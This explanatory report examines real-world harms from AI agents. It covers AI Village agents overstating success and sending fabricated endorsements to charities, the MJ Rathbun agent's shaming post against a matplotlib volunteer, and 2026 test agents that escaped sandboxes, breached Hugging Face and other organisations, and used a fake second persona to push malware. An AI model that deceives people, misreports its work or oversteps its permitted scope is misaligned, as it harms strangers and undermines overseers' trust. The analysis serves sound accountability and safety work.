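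The Claude agents also exaggerated when they weren't trying to persuade a charity. Opus 4, asked to test itself on a set of benchmark tasks, reported success on software that had no working functions. Sonnet 3.7 claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had not run a single test. It also reported sending outreach emails for its online shop and setting up pages on Instagram and Google, but a fan of the project wrote in to point out that it had done none of this. The false endorsements therefore seem to reflect a general habit of overstating success more than a sales tactic.

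The habit may have affected the Village's public record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries in AI Digest's timeline, which carries a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. According to one summary, the charity campaign received no responses, but Heifer had replied twice. According to another, Opus 4.1 probably won a games contest by finishing a game of mahjong solitaire. Tekofsky found that Opus 4.1 had not matched a single piece in the mahjong game it claimed to be winning.

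None of the accounts describes how the false claims affected the people who received them. Tekofsky doesn't separate the emails that arrived from those that bounced, so GiveDirectly may never have read about Heifer's loading tests. The claims could have misled recipients, since a small charity would reasonably give weight to the news that a large one had already adopted a tool. Heifer had replied to two strangers and turned the product down, but its name was attached to it anyway.

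### Did the agents know that the claims were false?

Tekofsky thinks it matters whether agents' false statements are deliberate, because developers can probably reduce accidental errors over time, while a model that lies on purpose is a different problem. In November 2025, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, Sage had not noticed any agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. The staff then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought and, Tekofsky reported in February 2026, found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. In some, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

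That is about one summary in 1,700. Many of the summaries probably concern only which button to click, so this isn't the rate at which the agents lied. Calculating that rate would require counting the statements they made to other people.

The review could also detect a falsehood only if the agent had stated an intention to deceive beforehand. Before Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers for the puzzle game, its chain of thought contained only the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That phrase describes what a marketing email usually contains, so a search for stated intentions to deceive would miss it. Tekofsky found no stated intention behind the Heifer claims either. Summaries can omit a stated intention, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answer. The 64 cases are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

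The review is also poorly suited to o3's falsehoods, which developed in stages. o3 often made up plausible placeholders for information it lacked. It proposed an invented name and password when asked to open a Twitter account, and it invented a person called Alex Doe as the subject of a personal website it was asked to make. Tekofsky suspected that the note marking such data as fake would disappear when o3 shortened its memory file. She compared the models and found that o3 invented placeholders and then forgot they were fake far more than the others did. The Village lost more than eight hours to an invented list of 93 contacts for an event because the other agents believed in it too. If o3 made something up on Monday and repeated it as fact on Thursday, its reasoning from Thursday would contain no sign of deceit.

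The recipients were equally misled in all of these cases, but the difference between the cases matters for preventing more of them. Searching the agents' reasoning for admissions would not have stopped any of the emails about Heifer, but a person who compared any of the drafts with Heifer's actual reply would have seen the problem immediately.

### An experiment on human volunteers

Sage's staff had made that kind of check a month earlier. On 8 September 2025 they gave the agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky recounts in *Research Robots* that the six agents chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. Opus 4.1 insisted on 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. Sonnet 3.7 added rooms, time slots and human experimenters, none of which existed, and drafted a form for screening applicants.

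The agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics board approval, but they had no budget or ethics board, and the Village makes its agents' work public. Staff sent three messages to keep them from misleading anyone and suggested a design without these promises. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, places the correction about confidentiality eight days into the project, before the main recruitment drive. The agents removed the promise of confidentiality and warned participants that their answers would be public.

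GPT-5 had meanwhile built its own survey. Tekofsky thought it made much more sense than Opus 4.1's, which asked people how they felt about the last digit of their birth year. But GPT-5's survey also promised payment and claimed an ethics review. GPT-5 didn't share it with anybody.

Thirty-nine people filled in Opus 4.1's survey, but when Opus 4.1 exported the results, it turned out that no experiment had been run. According to AI Digest, the agents had asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year so they could sort people into groups, but never built the sorting step. The volunteers had spent their time on a questionnaire that couldn't answer the agents' question, which is a small harm to people who had agreed to take part. Tekofsky notes that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes.

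The agents sent recruitment emails to people who had not agreed to any involvement. Tekofsky writes that Sonnet 3.7 ran a large email campaign, mostly to made-up addresses, and tried to reach the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.1 wrote personal messages to more than 25 professors at six American universities, almost none of whom took the survey. The two accounts may describe separate efforts, or one may name the wrong agent.

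The staff had some part in this. When they asked the agents to drop the false promises, they also reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers to find participants. The agents might well have turned to email without the reminder. But by the time the Claude agents began writing to charities in October, the staff had already recommended email for reaching the public and had seen the agents put false promises in their recruitment material.

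### The letter to Rob Pike

In December the agents' holiday goal was "Do random acts of kindness". GPT-5.2 wrote to The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, to thank the team for its work, and added that no reply was needed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to programmers, including Pike, who posted a screenshot of the letter with a furious comment.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, worked out what had happened. The Village's website loads what appear to be complete transcripts into the visitor's browser. Willison saved a copy and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, extract every entry that concerned Pike. Although an AI tool selected the entries, they are the Village agent's own messages with their original timestamps, and anyone can repeat the search.

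The first entry is from 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day. Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address by looking up a change he had once made to the Go project on GitHub and adding ".patch" to the URL, which brings up a plain-text version that includes the author's email. It typed the address into Gmail before its session ended. Two minutes later it had filled in the subject line, and by 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career. At 18:43 it announced that it had sent the email.

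In the entries, Opus 4.5 checked whether it had entered the address, subject and body, whether it had clicked Send, and whether the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the C# language, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. After completing three acts of kindness in about half an hour, it began considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson for the fourth. Opus 4.5 did not consider whether Pike would like to hear from it in any of the entries that Willison reproduces.

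The letter listed Pike's main achievements and thanked him for showing that the best solutions often come from removing complexity. It included the Village's web address and, at the bottom, a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system and that the project publishes all conversations with it by default. So Pike, unlike many of the charities, received an honest and clearly labeled letter, but by default the project would also have published any complaint he sent back.

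Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been this angry. Much of his post is about the AI industry's spending and damage to the environment, and he found it grotesque that such machines should thank him for striving for simpler software. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, describes him as a thoughtful sceptic of AI hype and therefore unlikely to enjoy the letter. The programmer Rich Hickey was just as angry about his letter. Willison reports no reaction from Hejlsberg or van Rossum. People who liked their letter, or deleted it unread, had little reason to write about it in public, so the published responses probably overstate how angry the average recipient was.

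The sender's name on the letter was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email strangers in this way. Anthropic had made the model but had nothing to do with running the experiment. Willison thinks signing the emails with the model's name was a bad design choice.

### Accuracy and permission

Willison had read Sage's November post about the false claims to charities and thought it "completely misses the point". He argued that agents are obviously going to make mistakes, and he objected to letting them write to real people unreviewed, as he later did in the case of the Stockholm café. In his view, a human must still decide whether to contact a stranger and take up part of their day.

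The letter to Pike supports him because it contained so few errors. A perfectly truthful agent could have sent the same letter. Better agents may bother more people. Most of the autumn's emails were never delivered because the Claude agents had invented the addresses, and an early wording of the November post, which Willison quotes, called this lucky. Seven weeks after the puzzle-game campaign began, Opus 4.5 could find a real address.

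Accuracy deserves more weight than Willison gives it, though. A charity that receives a truthful pitch for a benefits tool loses a minute or two. If the email falsely adds that Heifer is deploying the tool worldwide, the charity may spend an afternoon checking, and Heifer may have to explain itself. Permission doesn't make errors harmless either. The 39 volunteers had agreed to take part in the agents' experiment, but if the staff had not intervened, they would have done so believing in a payment and an ethics review that did not exist.

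People send fan letters without asking first, but there are reasons an agent should need permission. One is that a fan letter takes its writer time and effort, which limits how many anyone sends and is a large part of what makes the thanks worth having. Willison doubts that a thank-you note from an AI system can feel meaningful, and one that an agent wrote in six minutes, between two others, is a good example. Another reason is responsibility. A person who writes to Pike can explain why they chose him, but nobody at Sage had chosen him, so nobody there had a reason to give.

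Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter that Sage gives the agents email accounts to find out how well they perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which require dealing with the outside world. He expected that the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. But he said that Pike had had a bad experience and other people had reacted more negatively than Sage predicted, so the staff had added the instruction against unsolicited emails.

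He is probably right about the time. Pike spent a minute on the email and longer being angry about it. That doesn't answer Willison's question about who should decide to take up a stranger's time, however little. The estimate also holds only for one small project. If a thousand operators each reason that their agents' letters take up hardly any time, well-known programmers will have a thousand letters to delete.

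Binksmith's point about real tasks is the stronger one, since nobody can learn whether an agent can organise an event if no one is free to come. But the people who came to the park, bought the merchandise or subscribed to the agents' newsletters all chose to, and Tekofsky notes that the audience and customers were often people who already followed the Village. The unsolicited emails brought two refusals from Heifer and almost no survey answers. They also produced valuable evidence of how agents write to strangers, but Sage could have collected most of it without involving strangers, as Andon Labs did with Claudius.

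Binksmith also wrote that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently, so Sage hadn't really grappled with what to do about it. This is hard to accept in full, because the AI Village newsletter's archive dates the post about the 300 attempted emails to 21 November, nearly five weeks before the letter to Pike, and the recruitment emails to professors date from September. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed the instructions when the agents started writing to charities. The November post, which offers the false claims as "(hilarious) examples", suggests that Sage was slow to act because it treated the emails as evidence about the agents' honesty and gave little thought to the people receiving them.

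The AI Village's later rules come close to what Willison asked for, since the agents now need staff approval before they contact anyone who hasn't written to them first. In his June 2026 account, Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated how much recipients would value their messages, or didn't consider it at all.

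## Why did an agent attack a volunteer who rejected its code, and did it act alone?

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a post to shame Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request. The AI Village's agents wrote to strangers to thank them or win them over, and Willison considered Rathbun's post "significantly worse" than their thank-you letters because they had never attacked anyone's reputation to get code approved. Probably nobody ordered the attack. But the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears, and the agent's operator had set it up so that no person would read the post before it was published.

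### Two hours of work

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers have had to deal with a flood of poor code from AI tools, so the project wants a human who understands the change behind any new code. It also sets aside some easy tasks for beginners. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could run slightly faster if it combined columns of numbers in a different way. He worked out the solution, measured the gain and wrote it up as issue 31130, labelled "Good first issue". He says this took longer than making the change himself, but a newcomer could learn from it how to contribute.

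MJ Rathbun took up the issue instead. It changed three files and opened pull request 31132, claiming that the new code cut the running time from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, or by 36 per cent. Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the issue was for human contributors.

The agent described what it did next in a later blog post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The post lists one command that looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and another that searched for his past work on matplotlib. The agent found at least seven performance improvements of his that the project had accepted, including one that gave a 25 per cent speed-up. It then published a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its blog and linked to it under the closed pull request. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. By the agent's account, all this happened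 within two hours of submitting the code.

The attack was about 1,100 words long. It mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, because the project had accepted his 25 per cent speedup and he had rejected the agent's 36 per cent speedup. The agent was right that he had rejected its request because it was an agent, without reviewing the code. But it guessed at his motives, writing that its work had threatened him, that he was insecure and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact and searched the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". The agent's own account includes only GitHub commands, so it is probably incomplete.

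That account also leaves out that the improvement was Shambaugh's idea. He found the speed-up, measured it and left it for a beginner. He probably wouldn't have done that if he were afraid of being outdone by a faster programmer.

Shambaugh replied under the pull request, mostly, he says, for the benefit of future agents that might read the page. The agent then apologised, both there and in a new post. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves a copy of the post, in which the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. A few hours or days earlier, the lessons it drew had included "Fight back". The attack stayed online, and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

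Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and said they had set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator appears to have shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request, since its GitHub account became inactive soon afterwards.

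The episode is better described as public shaming than blackmail. Shambaugh calls it a warning about agents "executing blackmail threats", but a blackmailer threatens to publish something unless the victim gives in. This agent published everything at once and demanded nothing in private. The shaming did not get the pull request reopened.

### The persona file

The operator released the agent's SOUL.md, and Shambaugh reprinted it in full. As Bau Lab notes, the file is in the prompt whenever an OpenClaw agent starts, so when the model read Shambaugh's comment, its prompt also contained the following lines.

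The file opens by telling the agent that it is important and not a chatbot, then adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" The default OpenClaw file has "You're becoming someone" in the same place. An agent that takes the new line at face value has little reason to think that a maintainer who rejects its code might be right.

The next instructions in MJ Rathbun's file are to "have strong opinions," stop hedging and commit to a view. The default file also includes an instruction to have opinions, but it pairs this with one to "be genuinely helpful," which MJ Rathbun's file lacks. A cautious assistant might have written that it didn't know why matplotlib reserved the issue for people, but MJ Rathbun's file discouraged admitting uncertainty.

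The line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" probably contributed most to the attack. It comes under the heading "Don't stand down" and implies that opposition is bullying. Shambaugh had given a short, polite reason for closing a pull request, but the line gave the model a ready-made description of him as an aggressor. The prompt's instruction for dealing with aggressors was "Push back when necessary."

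"Be resourceful" is a sensible instruction for a programming agent, which should read the documentation before asking for help. Once the task had become an argument with the volunteer, the same instruction led the agent to look through his profile and past contributions. The agent concluded that "Research is weaponizable". Another instruction, "Champion Free Speech", gave it a reason to publish the result.

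Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file forbids leaking private information and permits almost anything else, but its first instruction is "Don't be an asshole", which the attack plainly broke. Perhaps the lines about standing firm had more influence on the model. Or it may have reproduced a kind of reasoning found in the human writing it learned from, since many people who see someone as a bully don't consider it nasty to hit back.

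The persona file explains why the agent was ready to fight, but it doesn't explain everything about the attack. The file calls for brevity, jokes and swearing, yet the agent wrote 1,100 earnest words, and the passages Shambaugh quotes contain no jokes or swearing. The form of the attack more closely resembles the angry posts people write when a project rejects their work, and models are trained on a great many of those.

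Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It contains no jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and no instruction to harm anybody. A blogger he quotes, Theahura, calls it "a very tame configuration". That is fair for most of the file, but not for the lines telling the agent that it is a god and should never back down. A single case also can't show how often the same file would lead to an attack.

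### Who wrote it?

Shambaugh considers two origins for the persona file. The operator may have written it more or less as it stands, in which case the attack followed from the operator's carelessness. Or the agent may have written much of it, with each revision influencing the next, so a small shift towards stubbornness could have grown over several weeks without anyone intending it.

The operator favours drift as the explanation. They say they don't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared in the file or changed. Early on, they had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it spent some time taking in what others wrote.

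However, both of those lines show signs that a person wrote them. The one about free speech contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", a mistake that language models rarely make. Shambaugh cites it, along with "Your a scientific programming God!", as evidence of a person's voice. The line about not standing down is the only one in his copy of the file with curly rather than straight apostrophes. Shambaugh noticed the same difference between the operator's statement, which has curly apostrophes, and the agent's blog posts, which have straight ones, and inferred that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor. By that reasoning, somebody also pasted in the line about not standing down.

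This isn't proof, because some models also produce curly apostrophes, and the agent could have copied a misspelt sentence from Moltbook. The file does tell the agent to inform its user whenever it makes a change, so the operator should have some record, unless the agent ignored the instruction or the operator ignored the messages. Shambaugh thinks the file's origin is a mix of the two he proposed, with the operator supplying several lines and the agent adding others. The two lines that matter most for the attack probably came from the operator.

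In a later post, the agent was unsure who had written its configuration: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It would know who had written a line only if one of its memory files recorded the author.

### How the post reached the public

Scheduled reminders let the agent act without a prompt from its operator, which a persona file alone could not do. The operator had told the agent to create reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself. They started it at intervals to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, write code, open pull requests and respond to comments. After Shambaugh closed the pull request, the next scheduled check could put his comment in front of the model even if the operator hadn't noticed the closure.

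The operator had also asked the agent to blog frequently about its work, reflect on how to improve and document its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. Nobody had asked for an attack, but a post about the closed pull request fell within these instructions. Publishing it required only the GitHub commands the agent already used for code.

The agent, MJ Rathbun, sometimes reported a comment to its operator before dealing with it, which would have given many owners a chance to step in. This operator gave up that chance by telling it "you respond, dont ask me", and describes other messages as equally short, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". MJ Rathbun seems to have shared the habit of asking for instructions that Shapira and colleagues saw in their laboratory agents, but its operator discouraged the habit.

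The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A provider that sees only part of an agent's activity is less likely to notice a pattern of abuse, which weakens one of the few checks that don't depend on the operator. The switching also means outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack, which company's safety training failed, or whether the same model wrote the apology.

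### The evidence about who gave the order

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval. He sees a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, or watched it happen and approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or had a chatbot write it in an ordinary chat.

Shambaugh's best evidence comes from GitHub's public records. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity, and Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. This 59-hour stretch included the pull request, the attack, which came eight hours in, and the apology. No one person could have kept typing that long, and the agent's research and two long posts followed one another faster than a person could have managed. The writing also suggests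 that the agent wrote its own posts. They are full of bold type, lists and short lead-in questions, while the operator's statement wanders and contains spelling mistakes.

This evidence is strong against a person posing as an agent, but it does little to show whether the operator ordered the attack. An agent that works around the clock can receive a message at any hour. The operator reported sending messages of five to ten words, and "Write a blog post about this guy" has seven. Such a message would have left no trace on GitHub, and the agent would have researched and written the post at the same speed and in the same style.

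The remaining evidence that the attack was unprompted is weaker. The operator denies ordering it, but their statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They almost certainly left out the word "not", because the surrounding sentences are denials, including a denial that they instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile.

The agent wrote in a comment on a proposed change to its website that, after the matplotlib incident, its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) on arguing. But in the same discussion it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment. The operator also says they told the agent only that "you should act more professional". Either the operator said more than they admit, or the agent elaborated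 on a short message, as the AI Village agents did with Heifer's letter.

Shambaugh argues that a troll would not have let the agent apologise, and that the agent attacked nobody else. That counts against an operator who wanted a fight for its own sake, but less against one who ordered an attack in a moment of irritation and was then frightened by the response. He also takes the attack staying up after the apology as a sign that no operator was present, but the operator says they were exchanging messages with the agent about the criticism, so they were around and left the post up.

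The agent's logs could settle much of this. The operator published the agent's persona file but not the log of the session in which it wrote the attack. If a commercial model wrote the attack, the provider may have kept the prompt, including any message from the operator. The GitHub record does not include what the operator typed on their own machine.

### The case for a person behind it

Some readers think Shambaugh was too quick to believe that the agent acted alone. Évelyne, commenting on his account of the operator's statement, found the attack too different in tone and concerns from the rest of the agent's blog. She suggests that the operator had invented a character and enjoyed playing it. In her view, the rejection was directed at what the character was, so someone who identified with it would have felt hurt, and acting through the character made it easier to retaliate. She thinks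 a model is unlikely to have kept up this character alone because, in her experience, Claude Opus fails to keep much simpler stories and characters consistent.

Shambaugh argued that this agent must have been unusually willing to write such an attack, because ChatGPT and Claude refuse to do so when asked through their own websites. A commenter called "ag" replied under his second post that a person would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination rather than a manipulative attack, and that this harmless-sounding request could have produced much the same text.

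Another reason for doubt is that, in the same weeks, people were passing off much of their own activity as that of agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots accounted for 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook, though it isn't clear whether that includes people who merely prompted their agents. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle of agents talking to one another was "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)". 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent".

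The operator also had a reason to say the agent acted alone, since ordering the attack would mean they had harassed a volunteer, not just been careless in an interesting experiment. They stayed anonymous, waited six days to come forward and published nothing that anyone could check. They may also have had a financial motive, because somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks outsiders looking for a quick profit more likely created it, and since the attack came before the attention, the coin does little to explain why it happened.

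The comparison with Moltbook is weaker than it seems. Posting there was a way to get attention, while MJ Rathbun spent days sending small corrections to scientific software, which attracts almost no audience. The change of tone is also easier to explain now that the persona file is public, although Évelyne doubts that the file is genuine. The operator's impatience with questions would explain why this agent acted where others waited for instructions.

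The possibility that the operator gave a short, innocent-sounding prompt is much harder to rule out, because the forensic evidence would look the same with or without one. Deciding whether the attack was ordered therefore depends mostly on the operator's word and a judgement about what agents are likely to do. Anthropic's laboratory tests, in which models threatened people to avoid being shut down, make an unprompted attack less surprising but can't show that one happened here. Shambaugh is probably right that nobody ordered the attack, but his 20 per cent estimate that the operator did seems low, and a third would be just as reasonable.

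### Which conclusions survive

Shambaugh says it doesn't matter exactly what happened, because either way harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. "ag" calls this short-sighted, since people who use AI to harass others benefit when everybody treats the result as an innocent malfunction. Which of them is right depends on the conclusion being drawn. The table shows whether the case would still support each conclusion under each possibility.

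| Conclusion | Operator wrote a combative persona file | Agent made the file combative by editing it | Operator ordered the attack | A person posed as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous person's software or account can damage a volunteer's reputation cheaply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody could have taken the post down and left it up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model will write such an attack without a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
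| An agent can attack a person without an order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Requiring approval before publication would have helped | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| An agent can become hostile by rewriting its own persona | No | Yes | No | No |

Shambaugh's complaint, in the first two rows, holds whatever the operator did, because he would have faced the same post and the same difficulty finding out who was responsible. The third row is marked "Probably" because the operator could have ordered the attack and made up the persona file, in which case the real instructions are unknown.

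The claim in the fourth row made the story famous, and by Shambaugh's odds it has a 75 per cent chance of being a fair conclusion. The fifth depends on the fourth, because requiring approval would not stop an operator who wanted the attack. Even if the fourth is true, the fifth is only "probably" true, because Shambaugh believes that the operator kept the agent running out of curiosity, and a curious operator might have approved the attack.

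The explanation in the last row is the most alarming and has the least support. It requires that the agent acted alone and also wrote the lines that set it off, but those lines look as if a person typed them. Shambaugh doesn't divide his 75 per cent between the two possible origins of the file. The misspellings and apostrophes make the agent's own editing the less likely of the two.

### What happened to Shambaugh afterwards

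Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. Commenters usually did so where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where they had started from his account or the full GitHub discussion. He thinks the post persuaded people because it was well written and emotional, and because checking its claims took more time than most readers had.

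This is a rough count by Shambaugh, the target of the attack, and commenters aren't a representative sample of readers. Some who took the agent's side had read his account and disagreed with the rule. One commenter on his blog, John, said matplotlib could have avoided the argument by rejecting the code on its merits. Shambaugh had by then explained that the maintainers would not have merged it anyway, because the speed-up turned out to be fragile and to depend on the machine. But they reached that view in discussion after he closed the request, so he couldn't have given it as his reason.

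Then Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the case and printed quotations that Shambaugh had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that false content about a person can "become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI tools. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotations, and that the chatbot had made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica confirmed that an AI had produced the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised.

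When the site retracted the article, it said that the article did not meet its standards, and some readers concluded that the attack hadn't happened as described. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the original text and give the specific reason for the retraction. Apart from that, he thought the affair showed that reputation still holds people and institutions accountable, since more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame and the reporter took responsibility. Nobody could be blamed for the agent's attack in the same way, and even when its operator came forward, they did so anonymously.

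Shambaugh also asked several chatbots to research him, and some broke off the conversation, which he credited to the big AI companies' safety filters. Commenters on his blog suggested that Claude stopped because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue, along with hidden instructions meant to hijack any other AI that read them. If they were right, Claude's refusals protected Shambaugh's reputation only as a side effect of other people's hostility to the agent.

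The volunteer was better prepared than most people to withstand the attack. He knew that its author was an AI agent and not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had already removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He worried that a later reader, perhaps an AI system that an HR department uses to review his next job application, might find the attack and believe it.

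The record has already become less reliable, though not yet in that way. Longterm Wiki's copy of the agent's apology includes a summary, probably machine-written, that describes the post as being about a programmer's frustrations with matplotlib and offering tips on drawing charts. The post contains no such tips, and the summary mentions neither Shambaugh nor the attack.

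## What happened to outsiders when test agents reached real systems?

Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had written the post about him, but most of the people and organisations that agents reached during security tests in summer 2026 didn't know an agent was involved. Some never noticed the intrusion. A student in Texas argued with two programmers who didn't exist. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible.

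The agents were supposed to attack only practice networks. Sometimes the operators had left them with internet access, by mistake or on purpose. In OpenAI's test, the agents broke out of a closed environment.

### What the organisations lost

OpenAI's agents spent a weekend in July inside Hugging Face's systems. They gained access to some internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. When it published its account, it was still investigating whether they had reached customer or partner data. It advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and check their accounts for recent activity, which made work even for people whose data the agents may never have touched.

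Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock and had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. They first gave the log to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It complained that usage policies restricted its investigation but not its attacker. It doesn't name the providers, and it did not yet know that the attacker was an agent being tested by a leading AI company.

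The three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure were affected in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the first organisation in four runs of one exercise, because its web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. The agents took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three cases but doesn't say what the rows contained.

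Claude Mythos 5 attacked the second organisation without having identified it. The agent had published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to the second organisation, a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic says it informed the three organisations and PyPI, but doesn't mention anyone informing the owners of the other 14 systems.

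In the third case, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before breaking into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Other disclosures followed within days. OpenAI's models had breached organisations besides Hugging Face, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations*. On the day AISI reported its own incident, OpenAI disclosed two more cases, including a break-in at a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). Digital Health Insights reports a similar admission from Meta in early August, about a model that got into another company's systems while Meta was testing it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists a government statistics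 portal among the places agents reached in incidents that developers disclosed between May and September. Google's models were also involved in at least one incident, according to AISI's follow-up study of its own case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026).

### The student and the maintainer

In AISI's test, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to persuade people. Its task was to break into a practice network. While searching the internet for a way in, it found a developer with two open-source projects, myNetwork and myPhotos, and wrongly concluded that they were connected to the exercise. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it made this mistake because the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in the practice network's records.

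The agent used the invented name miraholt31 to propose a change to myNetwork that contained hidden malware. It also emailed the developer and one other person under false names, and some of the emails included harmful downloads. It wrote to a Danish-speaking maintainer in Danish, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026).

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request by chance. More than 20 companies had turned him down for summer internships, and he was looking for projects to help with so that employers would see work on his GitHub profile. He posted a warning on the project's page that the pull request contained hidden malware. Demir told his story to Reuters, whose report Carrier Management (2026) republished.

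The agent replied that its code was harmless. It edited the proposal to remove the evidence, urged the maintainer to accept the change, and at one point claimed that the harmful code was left over from private testing. It then used a second account, "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork, to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked her for the independent check. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, summarizes the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

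Two people had now given Demir detailed technical explanations of why he was wrong, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude for a second opinion, and both the test and Claude confirmed his suspicion. Running the code carried some risk, because according to AISI's diagram the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of a person who tested it, most likely Demir. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

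In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, although it also mentions a member of the public who tested it. Reuters reported that the member of the public noticed it first. He had time to read other people's code because he didn't have an internship. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have caught the malware alone, and Reuters couldn't reach them. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

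Demir lost some time and, for a while, confidence in his own judgement. He had gone to GitHub to impress employers, and if the maintainer had believed the two accounts, the public page would have made him look as if he had accused an innocent contributor of spreading malware. Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was openly hostile and signed by an agent, whereas Demir faced polite disagreement from two apparent colleagues, which is harder to dismiss than an insult. He had no way of knowing that both accounts were the same piece of software.

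He thought he was dealing with a person until AISI contacted him. "I didn't think that an AI could be capable of lying to real developers," he told Reuters.

AISI considered this incident different from the other test accidents. According to The Record, AISI noted that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents involved deceiving people, and that the deception METR had documented earlier was aimed at automated graders. The AI Village agents had told charities many falsehoods by then, but Tekofsky found no stated plan to deceive behind them, whereas Mythos 5 planned the timing of a fake colleague's comment.

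GitHub suspended one agent's account for hosting malicious projects, and the agent appealed to get it back. Another agent left public messages on the site offering to cooperate with any others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. After the incident, GitHub removed this material and suspended the false identities.

### How long it took to find out

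The table shows when each group learned that the intruder was an agent under test. OpenAI's dates come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).
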